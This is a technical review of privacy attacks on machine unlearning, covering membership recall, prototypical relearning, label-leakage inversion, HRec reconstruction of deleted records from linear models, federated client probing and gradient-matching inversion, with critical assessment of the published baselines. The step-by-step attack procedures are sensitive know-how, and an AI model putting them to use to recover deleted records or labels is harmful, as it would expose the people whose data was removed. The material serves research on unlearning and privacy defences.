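A label can be more sensitive than the image it describes. If a hospital trains a classifier on scans, the label is the diagnosis, and someone who obtains a scan may not be able to tell the diagnosis from the image. An attacker with both the original and the unlearned model can infer labels by comparing them, but owners usually replace the original with the unlearned one. Three more recent attacks work without the original model. The Membership Recall Attack uses a pool of unlabelled images, the Prototypical Relearning Attack uses about five labelled images of the removed class, and the strongest version of a third attack uses no real images.

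### The Membership Recall Attack

*Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships* (Sui, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the unlearned model as an unreliable source of labels. "Membership" here means belonging to a class, not to the training set. The attacker has a pool of unlabelled images, some forgotten and some never in the training set, and wants the correct label for each. The attack doesn't reveal which images the owner removed.

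The attacker trains a second network, the student, as follows:

1. Blend random pairs of images from the pool. Most blends are nearly all one image with a faint trace of the other.
2. Collect the unlearned model's class probabilities for the blends and train the student to match them. After the first epoch, the target is a random mix of the unlearned model's probabilities and the student's own, which dilutes the unlearned model's mistakes.
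3. Run both models on the original images and compute, for every image x and class c,

   agreement(x, c) = p_unlearned(c | x) · p_student(c | x)

4. For each class, select the K images with the highest agreement, give them that class as their label, and train the student on them.
5. Repeat from step 1.

In the closed-source version, the attacker can only query the unlearned model and takes the final labels from the student. In the open-source version, the attacker has the unlearned model's parameters, also trains that model on the selected images in every round, and takes the final labels from it.

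Step 4 can correct labels because it ranks images within each class. Suppose the unlearned model gives a forgotten cat picture 60% for dog and 35% for cat, and the student gives it 50% and 45%. The agreement is 0.30 for dog and 0.16 for cat, so the usual rule would label the picture a dog. But ordinary dog pictures may score 0.95 for dog, so this one would rank far down the dog list. If the model has nearly stopped predicting cats, 0.16 may be among the highest scores on the cat list, and the attacker would then label the picture a cat.

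### Results on four datasets

Sui and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and datasets of 37 cat and dog breeds and 102 kinds of flowers. For each dataset, they chose five classes and unlearned about half of the training images in each class. This came to 12,500 images on CIFAR-10, 1,250 on CIFAR-100, 250 pet images and 224 flower images. The pool consisted of these images and the whole test set.

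Seven of the eight unlearning methods also appear in the Reminiscence Attack's tests. The eighth, UNSC, restricts parameter changes to directions that should not affect the retained data. The table gives the percentage of forgotten images labelled correctly after unlearning, after the closed-source attack and after the open-source attack, in that order. The original models labelled all of them correctly.

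| Unlearning method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 11.7 / 61.5 / 99.7 | 22.7 / 35.8 / 94.5 | 12.8 / 71.2 / 94.8 | 26.7 / 42.9 / 91.5 |
| UNSC | 3.1 / 51.3 / 92.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 / 98.5 | 30.4 / 66.0 / 97.6 | not tested |
| Boundary unlearning | 8.2 / 50.7 / 87.7 | 25.4 / 42.3 / 97.0 | 8.4 / 85.6 / 96.0 | 34.0 / 47.8 / 97.2 |
| Influence unlearning | 9.0 / 9.6 / 75.9 | 20.1 / 25.6 / 96.7 | 20.0 / 44.8 / 93.6 | 29.1 / 36.4 / 72.5 |
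| Fisher forgetting | 14.2 / 19.5 / 72.6 | 9.4 / 21.4 / 68.6 | 22.4 / 38.8 / 90.4 | 23.5 / 31.2 / 48.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.7 / 35.8 / 50.9 | 20.1 / 27.0 / 68.2 | 22.4 / 52.0 / 95.2 | 23.9 / 35.2 / 70.9 |
| Random labelling | 15.3 / 32.8 / 35.1 | 8.6 / 53.7 / 89.8 | 33.2 / 88.4 / 96.0 | 15.0 / 56.7 / 98.8 |
| l1 sparsity | 15.4 / 23.1 / 33.8 | 19.9 / 25.8 / 76.4 | 19.6 / 44.0 / 92.0 | 32.4 / 53.8 / 93.5 |

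Accuracy rose in every case, and it rose more when the attacker had access to the parameters. On the flower images, the attack worked even though the unlearned model was a transformer and the student was a ResNet.

The selection in step 4 accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. For SalUn on the pets, a student that only copied the unlearned model's probabilities classified 10.8% of the forgotten images correctly, slightly fewer than the unlearned model itself. Adding the selection raised this to 71.2%, and training the unlearned model too raised it to 94.8%.

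On the CIFAR datasets, the gap between the two versions also reflects a change in settings. On CIFAR-10, the closed-source attack selected 1,350 images per class, while the open-source attack selected only 113. The pool held only 1,000 images of each class that the owner had left alone, so at least 350 of the closed-source attack's labels for each of those classes were wrong. A stricter selection might have improved the closed-source results without access to the parameters. The comparison is fairer on the pets and flowers, where both versions selected the same share.

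Sui and colleagues summarise their results as "precise forgetting, easy recalling". They argue that SalUn and UNSC are easy to attack because these methods do little damage to the rest of the model, so its labels are less noisy. The closed-source results support this mainly on CIFAR-10. The largest gain was for random labelling on CIFAR-100 and the flowers dataset, and for boundary unlearning on the pets dataset.

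### Would a retrained model give the same labels?

The experiments don't compare against a model retrained without the forgotten images. This matters more than usual because half of the images in each affected class stayed in the training set. A retrained CIFAR-10 model would still be trained on 2,500 cat images, so it would probably classify forgotten cat images about as accurately as new ones. Xiao and colleagues found this with retrained models when images were removed individually.

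Test accuracy is therefore a rough estimate of the missing control's score. The original models classified 83.3% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, 64.3% on CIFAR-100, 89.5% on the pets and 93.9% on the flowers. Retrained models would probably do somewhat worse on the affected classes because they would have half as many examples to learn from. They would still classify most forgotten images correctly, so anyone could get those labels by querying the models with the images, without an attack.

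The closed-source attack doesn't exceed this standard. Its best accuracies on the four datasets were 61.5%, 53.7%, 88.4% and 56.7%, all below the original model's test accuracy. In 29 of the 31 tests, the student was also less accurate on the forgotten images than on the test images in the same pool. One would expect these results from a moderately good classifier that had never seen the forgotten images.

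The very low accuracy before the attack is also a sign of poor unlearning. If a CIFAR-10 model lost five classes completely and kept the rest, its test accuracy would fall from 83.3% to about 42%. Test accuracy was between 38.8% and 50.5% after five of the eight unlearning methods, and below 20% after the other three. The owner wanted to remove half of the images in five classes, but the models largely stopped recognising those classes. Much of the attack's success consists of repairing this damage. With SalUn, for example, the closed-source attack raised accuracy on test images from 48.6% to 69.7%.

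The open-source results are better evidence that the models retained information about the forgotten images themselves. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the forgotten images was higher than the original model's test accuracy for all eight methods. After UNSC, the attacked model classified 98.5% of the forgotten images correctly but only 59.8% of the test images, although both came from the same unlabelled pool. General knowledge of the classes is unlikely to explain a difference of 39 points. But the test figure covers all 100 classes, while the forgotten images come from only five (bowls, dolphins, mice, roses and trains), which may be easier than average. Comparing the forgotten images with test images from the same five classes, or running the attack on a retrained model, would show how much of the difference comes from this retained information.

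On CIFAR-10, the attacked model was 16.8 points more accurate on forgotten images than on test images after SalUn, but less accurate on forgotten images than on test images after random labelling, gradient ascent and l1 sparsity.

### Restoring a class from five images

The Prototypical Relearning Attack targets a whole removed class. Its attacker has a few labelled images of the class and wants a model that recognises all the others. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, first tried ordinary fine-tuning on a few forgotten images for one epoch. It generally restored little accuracy, and where it did work, the model got much worse at everything else. Their own attack needs no training. It writes the class back into the output layer:

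1. Run the images (five in the main experiments) through the hidden layers of the unlearned model and record the features of each.
2. Average the features. The result, p, is the prototype of the class.
3. Divide p by its length ‖p‖, and use the result as new output weights for the class, with no constant term.
4. Blend the new weights with the unlearned model's existing weights for that class:

   final weights = α · p/‖p‖ + (1 − α) · old weights

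Suppose the features are two numbers and the prototype is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the new weights are (0.6, 0.8). With α at 1, an image with features (6, 7) gets a logit of 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 7 = 9.2 for the restored class, while an image with features (7, −4) gets 1.0. If the images of the forgotten class still have similar features, nearly all of them will get a high logit.

The attacker needs the model's parameters. Ha and colleagues chose α so that accuracy on the retained data fell by no more than one percentage point, which would make the change hard to notice. Choosing α this way requires labelled images from the other classes as reference data. The model's operator, whom Ha and colleagues consider a likely attacker, would have these images.

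The experiments used ResNet-18 models, removing one class from CIFAR-10 and ten from CIFAR-100, and included a retrained model as a control. The table shows the percentage of forgotten training images that the model recognised after the attack, averaged over three runs. The last column shows how well each CIFAR-100 model performed on the retained data before the attack.

| Unlearning method | Recovered, CIFAR-10 | Recovered, CIFAR-100 | Retained accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
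|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (control) | 58.7% | 44.6% | 100.0% |
| Boundary Expand | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SalUn | 95.3% | 11.7% | 22.9% |
| DELETE | 83.8% | 31.7% | 98.8% |
| Boundary Shrink | 73.0% | 8.8% | 12.9% |
| UNSC | 71.1% | 73.6% | 99.8% |
| Random labelling | 64.1% | 30.2% | 23.6% |
| Fisher forgetting | 23.9% | 96.7% | 99.9% |
| Learn to Unlearn | 22.3% | 11.8% | 93.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.5% | 11.0% | 16.4% |

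Boundary Expand and Boundary Shrink are two versions of boundary unlearning. Boundary Expand trains the model to put the forgotten images in a temporary extra class and then deletes that class. This leaves the images grouped together, so five of them are enough to find the rest. Boundary Shrink relabels each forgotten image as the most similar other class. DELETE trains the model to keep its old probabilities for the other classes while it drops the forgotten one. Learn to Unlearn trains the model to misclassify the forgotten images.

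Six of the nine methods exceeded the control on CIFAR-10, though random labelling did so by only five points. On CIFAR-100, only Boundary Expand, Fisher forgetting and UNSC exceeded it. Four of the other six CIFAR-100 models were less than 25% accurate on the retained data, so their low scores probably reflect ruined models rather than thorough forgetting.

### A weaker blend separates the models better

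The control's 58.7% means that a model can recognise most pictures of a class it was never trained on once someone supplies five examples. Ha and colleagues also tried other values of α on CIFAR-10:

| Model | α = 1 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 58.7% | 27.4% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| SalUn | 97.4% | 94.7% | 76.2% | 36.1% |
| DELETE | 90.9% | 70.8% | 29.3% | 3.7% |
| UNSC | 74.8% | 45.6% | 15.7% | 0.6% |

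At α = 0.6, the attack recovers almost nothing from the retrained model but three quarters of the forgotten images from the SalUn model. This gap is 74 points, compared with 39 at α = 1. An auditor looking for residuals would therefore do better with a moderate α, although an attacker who only wants to recover the class would choose a higher one.

The old output weights may explain part of this. None of a retrained model's training images belong to the missing class, so training keeps that class's logit low, and blending the old weights back in cancels some of the prototype's effect. An unlearned model's old weights may still point partly towards the class, in which case the test at α = 0.6 would detect what remains in the output layer as well as in the features. The scale of the weights also matters, since the new weights always have a length of 1 while those of the other classes can have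 any length.

### Recognising people the model never saw

The need for a control is even clearer with faces. Ha and colleagues removed 500 people from a model trained on CASIA-WebFace, a face-recognition dataset. After the attack, the retrained model recognised 78.9% of the removed people's photographs. A good face-recognition model has to tell strangers apart, so a few photographs are enough to add someone new. The model unlearned with DELETE recognised only 25.5%, but its accuracy on the people it was supposed to keep had also fallen, from 99.2% to 86.8%.

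*Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) found the same pattern with linear probes. On CIFAR-100, a probe on a retrained ResNet-18 recognised 75.5% of images from classes the network had never seen, compared with 4.6% for a network with random parameters. Across the datasets and networks tested, recovery was higher where the original model was more accurate on the remaining classes. It is therefore harder to stop a more accurate model from recognising a removed class, even if no trace of the class's images remains.

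Ha and colleagues accept that their standard differs from the usual one. They want to stop anyone from restoring the ability to recognise the class, so they don't consider the retrained model the right reference. That is a reasonable goal for a model owner who must no longer identify certain people. An auditor checking whether the owner removed someone's data would still need to compare the unlearned model with the retrained one.

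### Finding the missing class without any images

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, try to find out which class the owner removed. Their main method is model inversion, which searches for an input that the model strongly associates with a given class. With the parameters, the attacker does the following for each class:

1. Start from several images of random noise.
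2. Change the pixels in small steps to lower the loss for the chosen class. The attacker adds penalties for large pixel values and for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and leaves the model's parameters alone.
3. Keep the image with the lowest loss for the class, run it through the model and record the highest probability in the output.

The finished images still look like noise to a person, but the model assigns high confidence to the images for retained classes and much lower confidence to the image for a removed class.

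The attacker then flags every class whose confidence falls below

threshold = mean − α · standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the classes, and α is a setting unrelated to the blend above. If nine classes reach 0.99 and one reaches 0.40, the mean is 0.931 and the standard deviation is 0.177. With α at 1, the threshold is 0.754, and the attacker flags only the class at 0.40. An alternative rule divides the outputs into two groups and flags the group with the higher entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities.

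Both rules assume that a class is missing. If nine classes reached 0.99 and the tenth reached 0.98, the threshold rule would still flag the tenth, because it would be three standard deviations from the mean. The entropy rule always produces two groups and flags one of them. The attack can therefore suggest which class is missing, but it can't show that a class is missing without a confidence level from a comparable complete model.

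An attacker who can only query the model uses a genetic algorithm instead. The algorithm starts with random images, combines parts of those to which the model assigns the highest probability for the chosen class, makes small random changes, and repeats. This still requires the model's probabilities, but no real images.

### Comparing output layers

Zheng and colleagues also describe two attacks for someone who has the parameters and a small sample of data like the training set. The attacker freezes the unlearned model's hidden layers and trains new output layers on small sets of images from different classes. The attacker then compares the weights of each new output layer with those of the unlearned model's output layer.

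One version multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results (the dot product). Under simplifying assumptions, including that different classes have unrelated features, the total should be positive for a retained class and zero for the forgotten one. The other version subtracts one list from the other and gives the differences to a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests.

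The decision tree needs examples of both retained and forgotten classes. Zheng and colleagues say at one point that unrelated data substitutes for the forgotten class, but their formal procedure uses the forgotten data itself. If the experiments also did this, the tree was trained with labels that a real attacker would not have. A version of the dot product method avoids this problem by using k-means to sort the totals into two groups without labels.

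### How good are the scores?

Zheng and colleagues ran their tests on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10, which each have ten classes. They removed either one class or three, using retraining and four approximate methods. Their success rate is the share of all ten classes that the attacker correctly identifies as removed or retained. The table averages this rate over the datasets and the five methods, and also shows retraining separately.

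| Attack | What the attacker has | One class removed | Three classes removed | Retrained models, one class removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, k-means | Parameters, some data | 85.2% | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Difference, decision tree | Parameters, some data | 91.6% | 96.1% | 93.8% |
| Inversion, threshold | Parameters | 98.5% | 91.2% | 99.8% |
| Inversion, entropy | Parameters | 98.5% | 89.2% | 100.0% |
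| Genetic algorithm, threshold | Probabilities only | 77.8% | 75.9% | 78.5% |
| Genetic algorithm, entropy | Probabilities only | 76.7% | 74.0% | 71.4% |

Zheng and colleagues compare these figures with 50% for random guessing, but that baseline is too low. When one of ten classes has been removed, guessing that none were removed is right about nine classes and scores 90%, and naming one class at random scores 82% on average. The query-only attack does worse than either. When three classes have been removed, guessing that none were removed scores 70%, and the query-only attack is only slightly better. Its results are therefore weak evidence of a leak, while inversion with the parameters clearly works.

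The dot-product attack also scores below 90% with one class removed, and the decision tree scores just above 90%. If the experiments scored equal numbers of output layers from forgotten and retained classes, 50% would be the right comparison for these two attacks, but the published definition of the success rate does not suggest that they did.

Inversion using the model's parameters works almost perfectly on retrained models, so it doesn't depend on any flaw in the unlearning. These models probably still have an output for the missing class, but nothing in their training raised it. By finding this unused output, the attack reveals which class the owner removed, but nothing about the images in it. The owner could delete the output, but anyone who knew the original list of classes would then see which one was missing.

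A model's wrong answers can similarly reveal which class was removed. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) reports that retrained models usually mistake images of a removed class for a similar retained class.

The MNIST results call for some caution because the models retrained without one digit still classified 28.3% of its images correctly, compared with at most 0.15% for the removed class on the other datasets. A model that was never trained on a digit should almost never predict it, so the "retrained" MNIST models may have had some exposure to the removed data.

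Inversion also becomes less reliable as the owner removes more classes. On retrained SVHN models, the white-box version deteriorated sharply beyond four removed classes, while the attacks on the output layers remained accurate. The threshold rule may explain this. Suppose all removed classes have the same low confidence and all retained ones the same high confidence. If one class out of ten is removed, its confidence is 3 standard deviations below the mean. The distance falls to 1.5 with three removed classes and to exactly 1 with five, so with α at 1 the rule would flag none of the five.

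## Rebuilding a deleted record by comparing two linear models

Linear regression predicts a number, such as a person's income, from a weighted sum of features. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang et al., 2024) showed that an attacker who has such a model's parameters from before and after a deletion can calculate the deleted record almost exactly. Researchers had usually considered these models a low privacy risk because they have few parameters in which to store anyone's data. The attack, HRec, doesn't depend on a flaw in the unlearning, since the model was retrained in full without the deleted record in every experiment.

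The attacker has the two sets of parameters and a public sample from the same population as the training data. The attacker has no training records and knows nothing about the deleted record.

### How the difference between the models reveals the record

Each record consists of a list of features x, whose first entry is always 1, and a target y. The model multiplies each feature by a parameter and adds up the results, which gives the prediction xᵀθ. Training chooses the parameters θ that minimise the sum of squared errors, and at that minimum they satisfy the normal equations:

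A·θ_before = b

Here A is the sum of xxᵀ over all the records, where xxᵀ is the table of products of every pair of features in a record, and b is the sum of y·x. Deleting a record removes its share of both sums:

(A − xxᵀ)·θ_after = b − y·x

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

A·(θ_before − θ_after) = (y − xᵀθ_after)·x

The bracket on the right is a single number, the unlearned model's error on the deleted record, so the right-hand side is the record's features multiplied by that error. Since the first feature is always 1, the first entry is the error itself. The attacker divides every entry by the error to get the features, then adds the error to the unlearned model's prediction for those features to get the target.

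For example, suppose each record has one feature besides the constant. The retained records, written as (feature, target), are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the deleted record is (3, 7). The unlearned model fits the retained records perfectly with a constant of 0 and a slope of 1, so θ_after = (0, 1). The fourth record pulls the original model to θ_before = (−0.8, 2.2). The entries of A are the number of records (4), the sum of the features (6) and the sum of their squares (14):

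A = [[4, 6], [6, 14]]

θ_before − θ_after = (−0.8, 1.2)

A·(θ_before − θ_after) = (4, 12)

The feature is 12/4 = 3. The unlearned model predicts 3 for that feature and its error is 4, so the target is 3 + 4 = 7.

If the deleted record had been (3, 3), the two models would have been identical. Bertran and colleagues note that nobody can recover a record that the unlearned model already predicts perfectly. Records change the model most when it predicts them badly or when their features are unusual.

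The published derivation has an extra divisor, which belongs to a version of the formula where A covers only the retained records. The divisor cancels when the attacker divides by the first entry, so it doesn't affect the recovered features.

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) had already solved similar equations using a single model, but its attacker knew every training record except one. The attacker could recover that last record exactly, whether or not the model overfitted. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) studied attackers who have both models and try to reconstruct part or all of a deleted example. HRec combines the two ideas, using the second model and some public data in place of the other training records.

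### Public data in place of the training data

The attacker can't compute A because it comes from the training data. Instead, the attacker computes the same sums on the public sample, which is this attack's reference data. Dividing A by the number of records gives the average product of each pair of features, called the second moments. These should be similar in two large samples from the same population.

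The public sample doesn't have to be the same size as the training set. If it were twice as large, every entry of A would be about twice as big. In the example, the product would be (8, 24), and the feature would still be 24/8 = 3. But the target would be wrong, 3 + 8 = 11, unless the attacker knew the number of training records and rescaled A.

An error in the second moments changes the recovered features. If the estimate from the public data is 15 instead of 14, the product becomes (4, 13.2) and the recovered feature is 3.3.

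The calculation can also be seen as a weighted average of the reference records, where each record's weight is the change in the model's prediction for it. If the four training records served as the reference data, the two models' predictions would differ by −0.8, 0.4, 1.6 and 2.8. These weights add up to 4, and the weighted sum of the features 0, 1, 2 and 3 is 12, so the average is again 3. For linear regression, an attacker could therefore use saved predictions on the public records instead of the parameters.

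How large must the public sample be? If M is the true table of second moments and M + E is the public estimate, the recovered record is proportional to

x + E·M⁻¹·x

This formula includes neither the number of training records nor the model's error on the deleted record. With exact parameters, a record is therefore no safer in a training set of a million than in one of a thousand. The reconstruction's accuracy depends on E, whose sampling error roughly halves when the public sample is four times as large. By a rough calculation, the relative error for normally distributed features is near √(d/m), where d is the number of features and m is the number of public records. With 100 features, the attacker would need about 10,000 public records for an error of around 10%.

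Bertran and colleagues say a "modestly sized" public sample is enough, but they did not test different sizes. They split each dataset into two random halves, one private and one public, so the attacker had as much public data as the owner had private data, and both came from the same source. Public data from a different population would leave an error in E that a larger sample could not remove.

### Other losses and fixed embeddings

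Models that predict a class instead of a number usually minimise a different loss, for which the formula above is not exact. Bertran and colleagues use Newton's method, which treats the loss near the original parameters as a quadratic function. The Hessian H, a table of the loss's second derivatives averaged over the records, then replaces the second moments:

n·H·(θ_before − θ_after) ≈ −(gradient of the loss on the deleted record)

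Here n is the number of records, and the gradient is how the loss changes with each parameter. In a linear model with a single output, the gradient is the record's features multiplied by one number, so the attacker can again use the constant feature to find the scale. The attacker estimates H from public data. For logistic regression, which predicts the probability p of one of two classes, H is the average of p(1 − p)·xxᵀ, so public records get the most weight when the model is unsure about them.

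For squared error the approximation is exact, but it gets worse the less the loss resembles a quadratic function.

With several classes, the gradient also reveals the label. The gradient for each class's constant term is the probability the model gives that class, minus 1 if the class is correct, so only the correct class has a negative value. If a model gives three classes 70%, 20% and 10%, and the second is correct, the values are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1.

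HRec also works when a fixed function, called an embedding, converts the raw input into the features that the linear model uses. This is common because developers often take a finished neural network and train only a new output layer. The attacker first recovers the deleted record's embedding and then searches for the input whose embedding is closest to it. The attacker must know the embedding function, and it must stay the same after the deletion. For larger models, H may be too big to store, but the attacker needs only its product with the parameter difference, which standard software can compute directly. *DRAUN* (2025) uses similar products when several participants train a shared model through a server. The server is the attacker and reconstructs the data that a participant has unlearned with a Newton-style update.

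### What the attack recovered

The tabular experiments used income data from the 2018 American Community Survey for New York, California and Texas. Bertran and colleagues deleted each private record in turn, retrained the model with the same settings and tried to recover the record. They compared HRec with two simple methods that use the same public data. "Avg" guesses the average public record, and "MaxDiff" picks the public record whose prediction changed most.

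They scored each guess by its cosine similarity to the deleted record and reported the results as curves rather than averages. HRec was nearly perfect in all three states against ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large parameters. It was also nearly perfect when the model used random Fourier features, a fixed embedding made from random waves. The models were weak and had not memorised the data. On the original features, they explained only 28% to 31% of the variation in income, and LiRA did little better than guessing at identifying their training records.

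Classifiers that predicted whether income exceeded $50,000 were harder to attack, because Newton's method is only approximate for them. HRec still recovered many records closely and beat both simple guesses on logistic regression and support vector machines, another type of linear classifier. But when the support vector machines used random Fourier features, MaxDiff did about as well, so much of the apparent success in that case may come from the public sample including people similar to the deleted person.

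The image experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Bertran and colleagues attacked a linear classifier on the raw pixels and two models that used 4,096 random Fourier features. HRec beat both simple guesses on all three datasets, and its CIFAR-10 reconstructions resembled the deleted photographs. The CIFAR-10 models were only 39.5% to 50.4% accurate, which again shows that even an inaccurate model can expose a deleted record.

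The advantage over the simple guesses was clearest on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, most pixels belong to the same plain background, so even the wrong digit can have a high cosine similarity. If every pixel is either −1 or 1, two images that agree on 90% of their pixels have a similarity of 0.8. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall scale of a reconstruction, so these scores don't measure how accurately the constant feature recovers that scale.

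HRec also produced closer reconstructions than Updates-Leak on CIFAR-10, without training 10,000 shadow models. But HRec had the parameters of two fully trained models, while Updates-Leak could only query the model and had to detect a single training step on the new image.

### Several deletions, regularisation and imprecise parameters

If the owner deletes several records together, the product is the sum of their features, each multiplied by the unlearned model's error on that record. Suppose the owner deletes two records, one with feature 3 and error 4, the other with feature 5 and error 2. The product is (6, 22), and the attacker recovers 22/6, or about 3.67, which matches neither record's feature. If the second error is −2 instead, the product is (2, 2) and the attacker recovers 1, which is not between 3 and 5.

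Quan and Montana (2026), in *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning*, proved that without further information, the same two versions of a ridge model are compatible with many different group deletions. An attacker who knew A could recover the weighted sum, but generally not the separate records.

Deleting records in groups doesn't hide which records were deleted. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, trained small, overfitted ridge classifiers and compared the versions before and after an exact deletion. The AUC for identifying deleted records was 0.9998 for a single deletion and 0.953 for a batch of 250. An attacker with only the new model did no better than chance.

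Regularisation, the ridge penalty on large parameters, is a smaller obstacle. It adds a constant λ to the diagonal entries of A, and HRec assumes that λ is zero. If the models in the worked example had λ = 1, an attacker who ignored it would recover 2.57 instead of 3. The error is large because there are only four records. In a large dataset, the entries of A are usually much larger than λ, and Bertran and colleagues got nearly perfect results both with tuned penalties and with none.

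However, they kept λ the same after each deletion. If the owner chose a new λ when retraining, that would also change the parameters, and an attacker who didn't know the two values could mistake this change for part of the deleted record.

The formula also assumes that both models have reached the exact minimum of their loss. Deleting one record from a large training set changes the parameters very little, so even small errors from incomplete training can obscure that change, as can noise that the owner adds on purpose.

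### Why differential privacy blocks the attack

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the probabilities of a training procedure's outputs, usually by adding random noise. HRec relies on attributing the exact difference between two models to one record, which the attacker can no longer do when noise is added.

In the worked example, adding 0.1 to the original model's slope changes the recovered feature only from 3 to 2.91, because the training set is tiny. With 4,000 records in the same proportions and the same error on the deleted record, the deletion would change the parameters by only (−0.0008, 0.0012). With the same noise, the attacker would then recover 2.34, close to the 14/6 (about 2.33) that the noise alone would give. A large training set doesn't protect a deleted record from an attacker who has the exact parameters, but it allows a small amount of noise to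 hide the record.

If the owner retrains with fresh noise, the unlearned model carries no information about the deleted record's contents. The attacker can learn about them only from the original model, and the noise in that model limits how much. But a person's record may contribute to many models before its deletion, and the attacker can combine them all. Bertran and colleagues therefore point to definitions that cover the whole sequence of released models.

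The guarantee also weakens for groups of records. Differential privacy bounds the effect of one record by a number ε, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), the standard bound for k records is kε.

Preventing reconstruction may take less noise than preventing membership inference. Balle and colleagues found that values of ε too large to stop a well-informed membership attack could still stop accurate reconstruction. But noise meant only to certify unlearning may not be enough. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) shows that proving a model resembles a retrained one can take less noise than privacy requires. Such a certificate does not guarantee that the noise hides the difference between the model before and after deletion.

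### Learning A from the server

Quan and Montana showed that an attacker sometimes needs no public sample. They study federated learning, where clients keep their own data and a server combines what they contribute. Each client converts its images into features with the same fixed network and sends the server its share of A and b. The server adds up the shares, solves for a ridge classifier and sends the result to every client. A malicious client can then do the following:

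1. Save the current classifier.
2. Send the server a known change to b, and record how the classifier changes in response.
3. Repeat this with different changes until the responses provide enough equations to solve for A, and then calculate b.
4. Cancel the changes, wait for another client to delete a record, and go through the same steps again.
5. Subtract the new A and b from the old ones. The differences are the deleted record's xxᵀ and y·x.

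The server adds the same regularisation both times, so it cancels in the subtraction. The client's own submissions serve as the reference data.

With 512 features and ten classes, the client needs at least 52 responses to solve for A once. In the tests with random changes, solving for A always failed with 51 responses and always worked with 52. But these changes were far larger than honest updates, so the server could easily have spotted them.

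A less conspicuous version of the attack used the client's own images, with 104 responses before the deletion and 104 after. It identified the labels of all 500 deleted samples on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and recovered their features almost exactly, though recovering the images themselves would take a further step.

This version did much worse when the server rounded the classifier from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers. It identified only 49 of 500 labels on MNIST, about as many as guessing would, and 183 on CIFAR-10. The rounding changed none of the classifier's 10,000 test predictions. But rounding was not a reliable defence, because the version with enormous changes still recovered 92 of 100 labels on MNIST and all 100 on CIFAR-10.

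The attack requires a server that accepts duplicate records and doesn't check who owns them. No other client may send an update while the attacker is solving for A, and only one deletion may happen in between. Under those conditions, the attacker can also undo deletions. After the server removed all ten MNIST classes one by one, the classifier's accuracy was 9.82%. When the attacker resubmitted the recovered sums after each deletion, accuracy stayed at 97.15%. The sums for a whole class were enough to restore the classifier, even though they generally didn't reveal the individual images.

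### Deletions that expose other people

The attacks above threaten the people whose data the owner deletes. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that exact deletion can also expose people who did not request deletion.

Suppose an organisation publishes the median of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, which is 40. When the number of values is even, it publishes the lower of the two middle values. If Alice, whose value is 60, asks for deletion, the new median is 30. This is another person's value, which Alice could not have learned from the first median.

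A median reveals one person's value even without deletions, so Cohen and colleagues also constructed a task that an organisation could perform once with differential privacy. An attacker who controls a few records and deletes them one at a time can still reconstruct almost the entire dataset from the updated answers. The attack works against any method that gives accurate answers for the remaining data after each deletion, including perfect retraining.

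Requiring differential privacy across all the answers together would prevent this, but it would make the answers much less accurate for some tasks. Cohen and colleagues instead propose a definition under which deletions may reveal the deleted values, but nothing more about the remaining people than the original output and those values already reveal. Publishing an exact sum satisfies this definition, even though anyone who sees the sum before and after a person's deletion can subtract to learn that person's value. The definition therefore doesn't protect the person who asked for the deletion.

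## Rebuilding deleted images by comparing two neural networks

Bertran and colleagues could calculate a deleted record because a linear model's parameters depend on its data through a simple formula. A neural network has no such formula, since each layer transforms an image before passing it to the next. In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead searched for an image that would have changed the network in the same way, a method they call unlearning inversion.

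The attacker is a company that hosts the model for its developer. The developer uploads the original model and later replaces it with the unlearned one, but the host keeps both. The host has no training images and doesn't know which unlearning method the developer used.

### Which way the parameters move

Each training step subtracts a small multiple of an image's gradient g, the list of how its loss changes with each parameter. Unlearning has to raise the loss on the forgotten image, so it moves the parameters the other way. Hu and colleagues mainly attack a method that does this in one step:

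θ_unlearned = θ_original + (η·m/b)·g

Here η is the learning rate, b is the number of images in a batch and m is the number of epochs. Each epoch uses the image once, in a batch of b, and so moves the parameters by roughly η/b times its gradient. The unlearning step adds all m of those contributions back. Rearranging gives the attacker the direction of the gradient:

θ_unlearned − θ_original = (a positive number)·g

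The attack's published formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would give a vector pointing away from g. The order used here follows from the definition of the unlearning step.

The attacker doesn't know the positive number but doesn't need it, because the attack needs only the direction. In the experiments, which used a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 128 and one epoch, the number is about 0.000008.

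### Gradient matching

The attacker starts from a dummy image x′, computes its gradient g(x′) in the original model, and adjusts the pixels step by step to minimise

−cos(g(x′), θ_unlearned − θ_original) + α·TV(x′)

The first term is lowest when the two directions agree. Suppose the model has three parameters, which changed by (0.002, −0.001, 0.002). An image with gradient (4, −2, 4) has a cosine similarity of 1, although its gradient is 2,000 times as long as the change. An image with gradient (1, 2, 2) has a similarity of 0.44. If the attacker subtracted the models in the wrong order, the first image would score −1 and the search would move away from it.

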